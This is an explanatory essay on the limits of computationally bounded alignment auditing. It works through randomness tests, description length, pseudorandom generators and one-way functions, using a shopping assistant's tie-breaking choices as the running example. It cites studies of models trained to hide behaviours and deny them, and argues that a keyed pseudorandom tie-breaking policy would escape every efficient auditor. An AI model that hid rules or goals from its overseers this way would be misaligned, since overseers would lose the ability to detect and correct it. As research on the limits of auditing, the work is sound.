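# Pseudorandomness and hidden structure in AI behaviour: what a computationally bounded auditor cannot see

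## What does an auditor do with behaviour that a goal does not explain?

Alignment auditing tests an AI system to find out what it aims at, and above all whether it has aims that its developers did not intend. The auditor, a person or a program, has limited computing time and a limited number of observations. A natural approach is to propose a goal, predict what a system with that goal would do, and compare the prediction with the system's recorded behaviour. The goal explains part of the behaviour, and the rest is the residual, usually called noise.

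On widely held assumptions, cryptographers can write deterministic rules whose output passes for coin flips under every feasible test. Such output is called pseudorandom. If an AI system used a rule of this kind to make the choices its goal leaves open, the behaviour that the goal does not explain would look like noise even though a rule produced it. Whether an auditor could notice depends on what "explain" and "look like" mean here, and both have exact definitions.

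Auditors already face a mild form of this problem. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to some country, and then trained them not to confess. They had another language model investigate. When the investigator could only chat with the target, its ten guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Even when a tool found good evidence, the investigator often failed, in part because it could not tell signal from noise. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a rule of thumb for this in the instructions to its auditing model: if the target keeps returning to one habit, the habit is probably real, whereas a target with nothing planted in it makes up a vague goal that changes from answer to answer. This is sensible advice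 for catching planted habits, but it relies on real structure looking regular to the auditor.

### A thousand ties

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends either product A or product B to each customer, and an auditor proposes that its goal is "serve the customer". This goal predicts the assistant's recommendations well except in 1,000 cases, where it predicts nothing because the two products are equally good for the customer. These 1,000 choices are the residual. The auditor can write them as a string of 1,000 bits, with 1 for A and 0 for B.

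Almost any goal ranks some options equally, so a residual of this kind can exist even when nothing has gone wrong. The customers lose nothing either way, but the sellers of A and B might care a good deal.

The obvious first step is to count how often the assistant chose A. In 1,000 choices, a fair coin would give A about 500 times, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 15.8. If the assistant chose A 560 times, the count is 3.8 standard deviations from 500, and a fair coin would give a result at least that far from 500 in about one of every 6,000 such records. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the assistant leans towards A.

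*A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), written for the US standards institute NIST, sets out the general form of this reasoning. The tester assumes that the record is random, computes a statistic whose distribution under that assumption is known, and rejects the assumption if the value is too unlikely. The P-value is the probability that a perfect random source would produce a record that looks less random than the tested one by the same measure. Testers usually reject the assumption when the P-value falls below a cut-off between 0.001 and 0.01. At 0.01, one truly random record in 100 fails by chance. The opposite error, passing a record that does have a pattern, has no single probability, because a record can be non-random in infinitely many ways, each with its own error rate.

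An assistant that strictly alternates between A and B passes the count, because it chooses A exactly 500 times in 1,000 choices. So the auditor also counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same choice. A thousand coin flips contain about 500 runs, give or take 16, while strict alternation contains 1,000 and a block of 500 As followed by 500 Bs contains two. NIST's *Guide to the Statistical Tests* describes fifteen checks of this general kind, including these two.

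An auditor of an AI system has a log of the circumstances of each choice, which a tester of random numbers usually lacks. Suppose half of the ties came up in the morning, and the assistant chose A in 280 of those 500 cases but in only 220 of the 500 afternoon ones. The total is still exactly 500 and the number of runs barely changes, but the gap between morning and afternoon is again 3.8 standard deviations. Searching the log can also produce false alarms. An auditor who tries 100 irrelevant features at a cut-off of 0.01 should expect about one, and must tighten the cut-off as the list grows. Features can also work jointly. If the assistant chooses A when exactly one of "morning" and "returning customer" holds, and the two are independent and each true half the time, then neither feature alone correlates with the choice. An auditor searching for such combinations among thirty yes-or-no features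 would have 435 pairs and more than a billion subsets to consider.

Compression is a less specific check, so the auditor need not have guessed the pattern in advance. If the second 500 choices repeat the first 500, the counts may look perfect, but a compressor that looks for repeats can store the record in little more than 500 bits. This breadth makes compression less sensitive. An ideal code for the 560–440 record saves only about 10 bits in 1,000, because a slight lean leaves each choice nearly as uncertain as it would be with no lean.

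An assistant's choices can pass all of an auditor's tests without being random. Rukhin and colleagues warn that "no specific finite set of tests is deemed 'complete'". For any finite list of checks that most coin-flip records pass, the assistant could go through all possible records in alphabetical order and adopt the first one that passes every check. This rule fully determines its choices, and describing the rule takes only the list plus one more sentence. For a long enough record, that description is far shorter than the record.

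Downey and Hirschfeldt (2019) recount in *Algorithmic Randomness* how mathematicians learned this through failed definitions of randomness. Champernowne's sequence consists of the binary numbers written out in order: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. In the long run every block of digits appears in it exactly as often as in coin flips, yet anyone who knows how it is built can continue it for ever. (An auditor with a short record would catch it, because 448 of the first 770 digits are ones.) In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed a stricter demand, that the balance of zeros and ones also hold in subsequences picked out by certain selection rules. Twenty years later Jean Ville showed that for any countable collection of such rules, some sequence satisfies them all and yet has more zeros than ones in every initial stretch. Ville suggested adding a further law to the list, but the longer list also has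 a counterexample. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf solved the problem by requiring a random sequence to pass every test that a computer could carry out in principle. This settles the definition, but an auditor cannot run all those tests.

### A goal as a short description

So far the auditor has only asked whether the residual has a pattern. A separate matter is how much the goal explained in the first place, and here the standard tool is the two-part description. Its cost is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H, plus the number needed to state the data x given H:

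L(H) + log₂(1 / P(x | H)).

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the principle that the best explanation is the one with the smallest total description length. An event takes one bit to describe if the explanation H gives it probability ½, and no bits if H makes it certain.

Suppose the goal "serve the customer" takes 100 bits to state. It gives each product probability ½ in each of the 1,000 ties, so recording the choices takes another 1,000 bits, for a total of 1,100. The model of a goal-directed system in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) likewise divides probability equally among equally good actions. The auditor could add "and lean 56% towards A" to the goal. Stating a whole percentage takes about 7 bits and saves about 10, so the total falls by only about 3 bits. The auditor could also write the entire list of choices into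 the goal: serve the customer, and in case of a tie recommend A, then B, then B, and so on. This leaves no residual, but it adds 1,000 bits to the goal, so the total is again 1,100.

Without that penalty on the hypothesis, the goal with the whole list written into it would look like the best explanation, because it leaves no residual.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that such a fit always exists, because any system can be credited with beliefs under which it would fail its goal if it acted any differently. Fit alone is therefore little reason to attribute a goal. A goal is a useful explanation when it is much shorter than the behaviour it predicts. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it plays to win at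 Go" fits on one line. A mechanical description works better for a falling stone, since Newton's laws predict its path better than any wish to reach the ground.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a score for how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. In the paper's example, a mouse heads towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, so the goal of getting the cheese scores 0.28 bits per choice, where perfect pursuit would score 1 and random movement 0. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69 instead of 0.28 and 1.) The assistant's thousand ties score exactly zero for the goal "serve the customer", whatever the order of the As and Bs, because no choice affects how well the customer fares. For the goal "sell product A", the 560–440 record scores about 0.01 bits per choice, which over 1,000 choices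 is the same 10 bits that the ideal code saved.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the shortest description of behaviour does not pick out the right goal. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. An assistant that aims to serve customers and plans well behaves exactly like one that aims to harm them and always picks the worst action for that purpose. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds only a few bits, so the two descriptions are about equally long, and no observation can tell them apart. The auditor therefore has to get assumptions about rationality from elsewhere. The argument is partly informal, and it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable.

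This ambiguity matters little for the residual, since both accounts predict the same choices and leave the same 1,000 ties open. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points to a more practical difficulty. Whether a method infers goals from behaviour or looks for them inside the model, it relies on someone being able to list and specify the candidate goals, so an auditor can only score goals that someone has thought of.

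The auditor might therefore drop the list of candidates and look for the shortest description of any kind. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts. It is small for "01" repeated 1,000 times, because a short program can print "01" in a loop. K(x) depends on the programming language, but its values in any two languages differ by at most a constant C that is the same for every string, because a program in one language runs in the other once an interpreter of fixed length is added in front of it. C hardly matters for a very long record, but it can matter a lot for one of 1,000 bits. A language could even be designed so that a one-bit program prints any chosen record, so the auditor has to fix the language before looking at the data.

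With the language fixed, a counting argument shows that short descriptions are rare. If every program marks its own end, no program is the beginning of another. Each program of length n − c or less can then be extended to at least one string of length n − c, and no two can be extended to the same string, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ such programs. Since there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, at most one in 2ᶜ can be shortened by c bits or more. If the auditor finds a description of the 1,000 choices that saves 20 bits, it has found a saving that is possible for fewer than one in a million coin-flip records of that length.

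No program computes K(x) for every x. A compressor gives only an upper limit, which a better compressor may lower. Finzi and colleagues recall Gregory Chaitin's theorem that for any given formal system there is a length L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L, although nearly all long strings do. An auditor can prove that a record has a pattern by exhibiting one, but cannot prove that a long record has none.

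### What a test with limited time can tell apart

Kolmogorov complexity also does not account for time. A short program for the assistant's choices may exist but take longer to find than the auditor has. Cryptographers therefore ask what a tester can detect with a feasible amount of computing.

A test is efficient if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the input (polynomial time). Counting the As among n choices takes about n steps, and comparing every choice with every other takes about n². Both are efficient, but trying all 2ⁿ strings of n bits is not.

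Such a search might look for a key, a short secret that makes a hidden pattern easy to compute and check. Suppose the assistant feeds each order number and a key, in this case a secret 128-bit number, into a fixed procedure that returns A or B. Anyone who has the key can recompute all 1,000 choices in a moment. Someone without it could try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. Whether there is a quicker way depends on the procedure.

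The advantage of a test measures how well it distinguishes two sources. It is the absolute difference between the probability that the test outputs "yes" on data from one source and the probability that it outputs "yes" on data from the other, so a test that ignores the data has an advantage of zero. For example, the test "are there more than 530 As?" outputs "yes" about 3% of the time on 1,000 flips of a fair coin, and about 97% of the time on 1,000 flips of a coin that lands on A 56% of the time. Its advantage is therefore about 0.94.

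An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length k. For instance, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible and 1/k¹⁰ is not, though both are tiny at k = 128. Multiplying a negligible quantity by k³, or by any other fixed power of k, leaves it negligible, so a tester who repeats a test that many times still has only a negligible advantage. The definition only describes what happens as k grows, so an auditor dealing with a key of a particular length needs actual numbers.

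Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart with more than negligible advantage. The two coins above don't meet this definition, since counting separates them. If the cipher is as good as cryptographers believe, a well-encrypted file is computationally indistinguishable from a file of coin flips, even though the two have completely different origins and anyone with the key can read the encrypted one. The definition covers every efficient test, including those nobody has thought of yet, so passing a finite list of checks is not enough to establish indistinguishability.

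The test's input also matters. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a model's answers to queries, such as the shopping assistant's recommendation for a given order. With white-box access, the auditor also sees the weights and code, which might contain a key. In the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, white-box access helped less than one might expect. Their best tool was black-box. It used an auxiliary model to write many opening passages for the target model to continue, and it raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. A white-box tool that adjusted the target's internal activity toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. But the targets had learned habits like flattery and self-promotion, and none used a key.

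## How can a fully determined sequence pass every efficient test?

No rule can produce a sequence that passes every test a computer could carry out in principle. If the tester has limited time, a rule that does more computing than the tester can provably produce a sequence that passes every test the tester can run. A rule with a secret key can do this with far less computing than the tester, but only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs, and nobody has proved that they exist.

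### Why unlimited testing catches every rule

Martin-Löf's 1966 definition of randomness applies to infinite sequences, so suppose that the shopping assistant settles ties forever. In a Martin-Löf test, a program generates a series of sets of suspicious sequences. A sequence of fair coin flips lands in the m-th set with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ, and a sequence fails the test if it is in every set. In a test for "every second choice is A", for example, the m-th set would contain the sequences in which choices 2, 4, 6, …, 2m are all A.

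Coin flips fail any one test with probability zero. There are only countably many tests, because there are only countably many programs, so coin flips pass all of them at once with probability one. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen recount in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* that Martin-Löf also found a universal test, which rejects every sequence that any other test rejects.

A sequence Z that some program prints always fails some test. To construct one, let the m-th set contain all sequences that begin with the first m entries of Z. A sequence of fair coin flips lands in this set with probability exactly 2⁻ᵐ, while Z lies in every set. The test checks whether a sequence is the one the program prints. It is a valid test, but an auditor could choose it deliberately only if they already had the program.

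### Betting on the next choice

Time limits are easier to impose if the tester is a gambler. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before each tie it looks at the earlier choices and stakes any part of its capital on A or B at even odds. If M(x) is its capital after the record x, even odds mean that

M(x) = (M(xA) + M(xB)) / 2.

Jean Ville introduced such functions in the 1930s and called them martingales. The gambler succeeds on an infinite sequence if its capital grows beyond every bound.

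On a finite record, the gambler's capital measures the evidence against a fair coin. Its average over all records of a given length is 1, so at most one record in K can bring it to K or more. A gambler who always stakes 12% of its capital on A ends up with about 1,360 on the record with 560 As and 440 Bs. If it chose this strategy in advance, it can reject the fair coin with a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000. (The base-2 logarithm of 1,360 is about 10, the number of bits the ideal code saved on the same record.) As Ville noticed, a gambler can also combine strategies by dividing its capital among them, and the total grows without bound exactly when one of the parts does.

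Around 1970, Claus-Peter Schnorr asked which sequences withstand every computable betting strategy. No computable sequence does, because a gambler who has the program can bet everything on the entry it prints next. Schnorr also briefly considered strategies that run in polynomial time, and Jack Lutz, Klaus Ambos-Spies, Elvira Mayordomo and others later developed the theory. A sequence is polynomial-time random if no polynomial-time betting strategy succeeds on it.

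### Out-computing the tester

Abraham Wald found a simple version of the construction in the 1930s. If the auditor plans to compare mornings with afternoons and new customers with returning ones, the shopping assistant can keep a separate tally for each of the four combinations and alternate between A and B within each. The choices then balance in every group the auditor compares. The same method works for n features, with 2ⁿ combinations. But a gambler who keeps the same four tallies can still predict the choices, because the method is designed only to pass the auditor's planned comparisons.

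The assistant can withstand every gambler with a given time limit by putting them all on the list. It gives the r-th strategy a starting capital of 2⁻ʳ and combines the strategies into one gambler, whose capital after the choices x is L(x). At each tie, L(xA) and L(xB) average to L(x), so they cannot both exceed L(x). The assistant chooses A if L(xA) is no larger than L(x), and otherwise B. The combined capital therefore never rises above its starting value of 1. This means the r-th strategy can multiply its own stake by at most 2ʳ, however long it plays, so no strategy on the list succeeds.

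This proof needs no unproven assumption, but the assistant has to simulate every gambler it wants to withstand. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each gambler may take t(n) steps for a record of length n, a combined gambler needs about t(n) × n × log n steps. For t(n) = n² and a record of 1,000 choices, ignoring constants, each gambler takes a million steps and the combined gambler takes ten billion. The assistant must also repeat this work for every choice it makes.

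Nies and Stephan (2017), in *Closure of resource-bounded randomness notions under polynomial time permutations*, use a sequence computable in 2⁵ⁿ steps on which no gambler limited to 2⁴ⁿ steps succeeds. They also note that any time limit that outgrows all polynomials, such as n^(log n), is enough to compute a polynomial-time random sequence. In that case, the rule that generates the sequence adds the gamblers' strategies to its list one at a time, each once the sequence so far is long enough for the time limit to cover the simulation. Such a limit can still be large, as n^(log n) is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000.

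An auditor with somewhat more time than the assistant can run the same construction and predict every choice. The order of reading also matters. Nies and Stephan prove that moving early entries far enough back makes some polynomial-time random sequences predictable, because the gambler is allowed more time at later positions. An AI system usually has to answer within seconds or minutes, while an auditor can spend months on the log, so a deployed system can't practically hide a rule by out-computing the auditor.

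### A cheap rule with a secret key

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic, efficient procedure that stretches a short random seed, which serves as the key, into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from coin flips. The generator runs in a fixed polynomial time, say k² steps for a key of k bits, but its output must pass tests that take far longer, such as k¹⁰ or k¹⁰⁰ steps.

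A pseudorandom generator's output is far from random in the statistical sense. With a 128-bit key, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records of 1,000 binary choices. A tester with unlimited time could list every record the generator can produce and check whether the assistant's record is among them. This test would mistake coin flips for the generator's output with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁷², but an efficient tester doesn't have time to make the list.

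A generator produces one long string from beginning to end. To compute its choice for order number 83,112 directly and give the same answer if the order comes up again, the assistant needs a pseudorandom function, which a key selects from a large family. The tester may query the function on any inputs, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and still cannot efficiently tell it from a table filled with coin flips.

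In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build such a function from any generator that doubles the length of its seed. The assistant applies the generator to the key and splits the output into two halves. It keeps the left half if the first bit of the order number is 0, and the right half otherwise. It then applies the generator to the half it kept, chooses again using the second bit, and continues until it has used every bit. With a 40-bit order number, it can reach any of about a trillion answers in 40 rounds without storing the table. In practice, programmers use a standard cipher such as AES, and rely on its record of withstanding attacks rather than on a proof.

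### From a test to a prediction

A pseudorandom generator has to pass every efficient test, but Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that it is enough to consider tests that guess the next bit from the bits before it. A generator is pseudorandom if and only if no efficient predictor guesses correctly with probability more than negligibly above ½.

One half of this is easy, because any good predictor can be turned into a test that answers "yes" when the predictor guesses a bit correctly. For the other half, suppose some efficient test has an advantage of ε on strings of n bits. Yao's proof turns this test into a predictor, using a method called the hybrid argument.

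Imagine a row of mixed sources H₀, H₁, …, Hₙ. A string from Hᵢ consists of the first i bits of the generator's output followed by n − i coin flips. So H₀ is pure coin flips and Hₙ is the generator's whole output. Let pᵢ be the probability that the test answers "yes" on a string from Hᵢ. We can assume that "yes" is more likely on the generator's output, since otherwise we could swap the answers. Then

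ε = pₙ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁).

The n steps add up to ε, so they average ε/n. Neighbouring sources differ in only one bit, which comes from the generator in Hᵢ and from a coin flip in Hᵢ₋₁.

The predictor picks a position i at random and receives the first i − 1 bits of the generator's output. It guesses bit i by flipping a coin, fills the remaining positions with more coin flips, and runs the test on the full sequence. The predictor keeps its guess if the test outputs "yes" and switches to the opposite bit if it outputs "no".

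To see how often this works, let qᵢ be the probability of a "yes" when bit i is wrong. In Hᵢ₋₁ that bit is right half the time, so pᵢ₋₁ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. The predictor succeeds if its guess was right and the test answered "yes", or if its guess was wrong and the test answered "no". The probability of this is

pᵢ/2 + (1 − qᵢ)/2 = ½ + (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁),

which on average over all positions is ½ + ε/n. If ε is not negligible, neither is ε/n, because n is at most polynomial in the key length.

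The loss is large. A test with an advantage of 0.1 on 1,000 choices gives a predictor that is right 50.01% of the time, and it would take 25 million guesses for this edge to equal one standard deviation of chance variation. An auditor who has found a working test should therefore use the test itself. Yao's theorem is more useful to the designer of a generator, who only has to show that the next bit is unpredictable to guarantee that the generator passes every other efficient test.

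The hybrid argument also shows that a generator needs to stretch its seed by only one bit. If it turns k bits into k + 1, the assistant can use the extra bit as its choice, feed the other k bits back in as a new seed, and repeat this 1,000 times. Replacing the rounds with coin flips one at a time shows that a tester's advantage on the whole record is at most 1,000 times its advantage on a single round, so it is still negligible if the single-round advantage is negligible.

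### One-way functions

Pseudorandom generators and functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. One direction is simple to prove, because a generator that stretches its seed far enough is itself one-way. If someone could efficiently recover seeds from its outputs, they could test a string by looking for a seed that produces it. The search would often succeed on the generator's output and almost never on truly random strings.

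The other direction took longer to prove. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, recall a construction from the 1980s for the special case where the one-way function f rearranges the k-bit strings, so that no two have the same value. In the simplest version, the seed is two random k-bit strings, s and r. The generator outputs f(s), then r, then one extra bit, which is 1 if s has an odd number of ones in the positions where r has a one. The first 2k bits are perfectly random. They also determine the last bit, since f(s) belongs to only one s. But Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that anyone who could efficiently predict this bit noticeably better than chance could also recover s from f(s), which is infeasible if f is one-way. In 1999 Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby published a construction that works for every one-way function.

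Whether one-way functions exist is an open problem. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then none exist, because it is easy to check whether a proposed input gives the right output. A proof that one-way functions exist would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would be enough for them to exist. The evidence that they exist is that people have tried for decades to invert the leading candidates and failed. Liu and Pass list factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems as sources of candidates, and note that a quantum computer could break the classic ones based on factoring and discrete logarithms. Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any function is.

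### Describing, running and finding a pattern

We can measure a hidden pattern by the length of its description, the time that description takes to run, and the time it takes to find. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length. Strict alternation has a short description that is quick to run and easy to find. The sequence that no gambler with a given time limit can beat also has a short description, but running it takes longer than that limit. The output of a pseudorandom generator has a short description (the seed and the generator's program) that runs quickly but is hard to find.

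The description is much shorter than a record of a million choices generated from a 1,000-bit seed, but it might not be shorter than a record of just 1,000 choices, because the program of a real cipher can be longer than that record.

The search must fail because its success would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. Suppose an efficient algorithm often found a fast program at least 20 bits shorter than the record when the record came from a generator. On coin flips it would almost never succeed because, as *The program is still there* (2026) points out, few strings have such short programs. The paper also shows that if P = NP, an algorithm could efficiently find the shortest length at which a fast program for the record exists, then build the program bit by bit, checking at each step whether some completion still works.

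Without time limits, the sequences that have short descriptions are also the ones a gambler can profit from. Mathematicians compare the two properties by letting the house take a cut of the gambler's capital each round and asking how large the cut can be while the gambler still wins. Nandakumar and colleagues set the cut with a parameter s. Each round multiplies the gambler's average capital by 2^(s−1), so the game is fair at s = 1 and the cut grows as s falls. Suppose every second choice is A and the others are coin flips. A gambler who bets only on the sure choices multiplies its capital by 2ˢ × 2^(s−1) = 2^(2s−1) every two rounds, which is more than 1 if s is above ½. The sequence's betting score is therefore ½, which matches the half a bit per choice that its shortest description takes.

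The two scores agree for every sequence if gamblers and programs have unlimited time, and also if both are limited to polynomial memory. John Hitchcock and N. V. Vinodchandran asked whether they also agree when both are limited to polynomial time. Nandakumar and colleagues prove that they do not if one-way functions exist. In that case, some sequences have fast descriptions that take almost zero bits per choice, but the betting score of these sequences is almost 1, so an efficient gambler can win only if the cut is very small.

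The proof applies a generator to fresh seeds, in blocks that double in length. If a gambler won on such sequences with positive probability, a tester could use it to break the generator. The tester would generate a random beginning from its own seeds, append the string under test, and check whether the gambler's capital rose sharply on that string, which almost never happens on coin flips. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) identifies a stronger kind of gambler without this weakness, because it can count the solutions of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For instance, it could count how many of the keys that fit the record so far lead to A next and how many lead to B.

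A related gap separates compression from prediction. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a good next-token predictor, such as a language model, is equivalent to a good compressor that preserves alphabetical order, up to a difference of 2 bits. If one-way functions exist, the equivalence fails for compressors that don't preserve order. An efficient compressor can then shrink some sources to the theoretical minimum, while every efficient predictor wastes a number of bits proportional to the length of the string.

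One example of such a source is a record that consists of a generator's output followed by its seed. A compressor can keep only the seed and recompute the output from it. An efficient predictor that reads from left to right can do little better than guess the output, because the seed appears only afterwards. An auditor who scores explanations by how well they predict the next choice could therefore miss a pattern that is easy to check in the complete log.

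### Why the key has to be random

For any particular key, there is a short, efficient test that detects it. The test has the key written into it, computes the record that key would produce, and outputs "yes" if the assistant's record matches. It always outputs "yes" when the assistant used that key, whereas a record of 1,000 coin flips would match with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Pseudorandomness is a property of a way of producing records, not of a single finite record. Someone draws a key at random, and the tester has to choose a test without knowing the key. The tester could write many keys into the test, but even a list of 2⁶⁰ keys would contain a random 128-bit key with a probability of only 2⁻⁶⁸, about one in 300 billion billion.

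The guarantee disappears if the key is easy to guess or leaks. If a developer used the system's release date as the key, an auditor who suspected this could try every date of the past thirty years in about 11,000 attempts. If all copies of a system share a key and it leaks from one copy, anyone who obtains it can test them all.

Efficient gamblers still fail on each of the infinite sequences of Nandakumar and colleagues, even though each is a single fixed sequence. The sequences keep using new seeds, and no betting strategy can have infinitely many seeds written into it.

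### How hard is it to measure structure?

An auditor would like a tool that measures how much structure a residual has. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but a version with a time limit can be computed. For a time limit t, let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. An auditor can compute Kᵗ(x) by running every program of length up to about n for t(n) steps, but this takes exponential time.

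Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some fixed polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all strings of length n, once n is large enough. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit of at least (1 + δ)n steps, for any constant δ > 0.

This is a weak requirement, because nearly all strings have almost no structure. An algorithm that always reports "1,000 bits" for a record of 1,000 choices is within about 10 bits of the truth for 99.9% of all records. By Liu and Pass's theorem, an algorithm that did only slightly better could be used to invert every candidate one-way function.

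To get a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ, the proof uses a function whose input is a number ℓ and a long string. The function runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, then outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert this function could find the Kᵗ of a record by looking for a program of length 1 that prints it, then one of length 2, and so on. The first length that works is Kᵗ. The inverter may fail on some inputs, but the function prints each record with at least 1/poly(n) times the probability that coin flips would produce it. An inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs therefore cannot fail often on random records.

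The proof of the opposite direction starts from the fact that a generator's outputs have a small Kᵗ, while coin flips nearly always have a large one. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm that computed Kᵗ correctly for every string would break every generator. But an algorithm that is right about most strings could still be wrong about all of a generator's outputs, since 2¹²⁸ records are a tiny share of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. Liu and Pass therefore use generators that add only a few bits to the seed and keep nearly all of its randomness. The outputs then make up a substantial share of all strings, so the algorithm's errors are too rare to cover most of them.

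If one-way functions exist, no efficient tool can reliably measure how much quickly computable structure a residual has. The theorem gives no reason to think that a particular AI system contains a hard pattern, and an assistant that alternates between A and B is still easy to catch. The theorem also concerns strings drawn uniformly at random, which an AI system's behaviour rarely resembles, but Rahul Ilango, Hanlin Ren and Rahul Santhanam have extended the equivalence to strings from any efficient source, as *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) notes. That paper argues for a similar equivalence in the quantum setting, between "one-way puzzles" (a quantum relative of one-way functions) and the difficulty of measuring a quantum version of Kᵗ.

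In their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note that an algorithm which recognises compressible data does not automatically produce the short description. In Liu and Pass's setting, however, the difference between recognising structure and finding it disappears for typical strings, because computing the length of the shortest fast program is hard on average if and only if producing the program is.

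If one-way functions did not exist, auditors would have a powerful way to predict an assistant's behaviour. Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that one-way functions fail to exist exactly when "universal extrapolation" is possible. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines this to mean that, for any efficient program that uses random bits, an efficient algorithm can take the program's output and draw random bits that would have produced it, with almost exactly the right probabilities. (The precise equivalence only requires this to work for infinitely many input lengths.) An auditor who suspected a certain type of keyed rule could use such an algorithm to draw keys that fit the record and predict what the assistant will do next. The same algorithm would break private-key encryption and digital signatures, which also need one-way functions.

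### Which records are the hard ones?

Liu and Pass's 2020 theorem concerns average strings. They have since looked for particular strings that an efficient algorithm must get wrong, and in 2025 they considered strings at the boundary between structured and random. For a record of 1,000 choices, the algorithm has to decide whether the shortest fast description takes at least 999 bits or between about 990 and 998. (The exact definition uses two time limits.) They showed that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm fails on some of these boundary cases, but they had to use either an unusual version of Kᵗ or a strong assumption about removing randomness from algorithms.

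Liu and Pass assume much less in *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026). If the programs that print the record may flip coins, the equivalence holds without any further assumption. For ordinary programs, it holds under the standard assumption that some problems solvable in exponential time require circuits of exponential size. The paper reports that no general algorithm is known to compute Kᵗ substantially faster than brute force, although specially built circuits can compute it with size roughly 2^(4n/5) instead of 2ⁿ.

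These boundary records save at most about ten bits in 1,000, which an auditor might ignore. But hardness at the boundary implies that one-way functions exist, and a cryptographer can use a one-way function to build a generator that stretches 1,000 bits into a million. The generator's records can be described in far fewer than a million bits, yet they still pass every efficient test.

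## Can the pursuit of a goal be hidden in choices that look random?

An assistant that breaks ties with a pseudorandom function can follow a fixed rule without any efficient auditor noticing, as long as nobody else has the key and the same tie never comes up twice. Anyone given the key can confirm that the assistant follows the rule. But if the rule made product A sell noticeably better than product B, the auditor could detect this by counting sales.

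### The keyed policy

Suppose the shopping assistant could follow either of two policies. Both recommend whichever product is better for the customer. In a tie, the honest policy flips a fair coin. The keyed policy computes Fₖ(x), where x is the order number, k is a secret 128-bit key and F is a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. It recommends A if the result is 1 and B if the result is 0.

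Suppose an efficient auditor could tell the two policies apart with advantage ε. A codebreaker could use this auditor to attack F. The codebreaker has a box that answers queries using either Fₖ, with a random key they don't know, or a table of coin flips, and wants to find out which. They run a copy of the assistant that has no rule for ties and let the auditor submit orders to it. Whenever an order is a tie, the codebreaker sends its number to the box and recommends A or B according to the answer.

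If the box contains Fₖ, the auditor is testing exactly the keyed policy. If it contains coin flips and no order number repeats, the auditor is testing exactly the honest policy. The codebreaker adopts the auditor's verdict, so it has the same advantage ε against F. No efficient attack has more than a negligible advantage against F, because F is pseudorandom, so ε is negligible.

This covers every efficient auditor, including one who chooses each order after studying the earlier answers. It also covers those who use the rest of the log, because the codebreaker's copy of the assistant reproduces everything except the ties. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) uses the same argument for watermarks, hidden signals that let a company recognise text from its own model. The scheme uses F only by sending it queries, so replacing F with a truly random function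 changes any efficient tester's success by a negligible amount. More generally, according to an overview from the Weizmann Institute, pseudorandom functions can replace random ones in any efficient application.

The auditor cannot learn an approximate version of the rule either. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* notes that no efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions that contains a pseudorandom family, even if it can query the function on any inputs it chooses and only has to approximate it. An approximate rule would predict the outcomes of new ties better than chance. The auditor could then distinguish the choices from coin flips, which no efficient auditor can do if the choices are pseudorandom.

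### Discretion, secrecy and repeats

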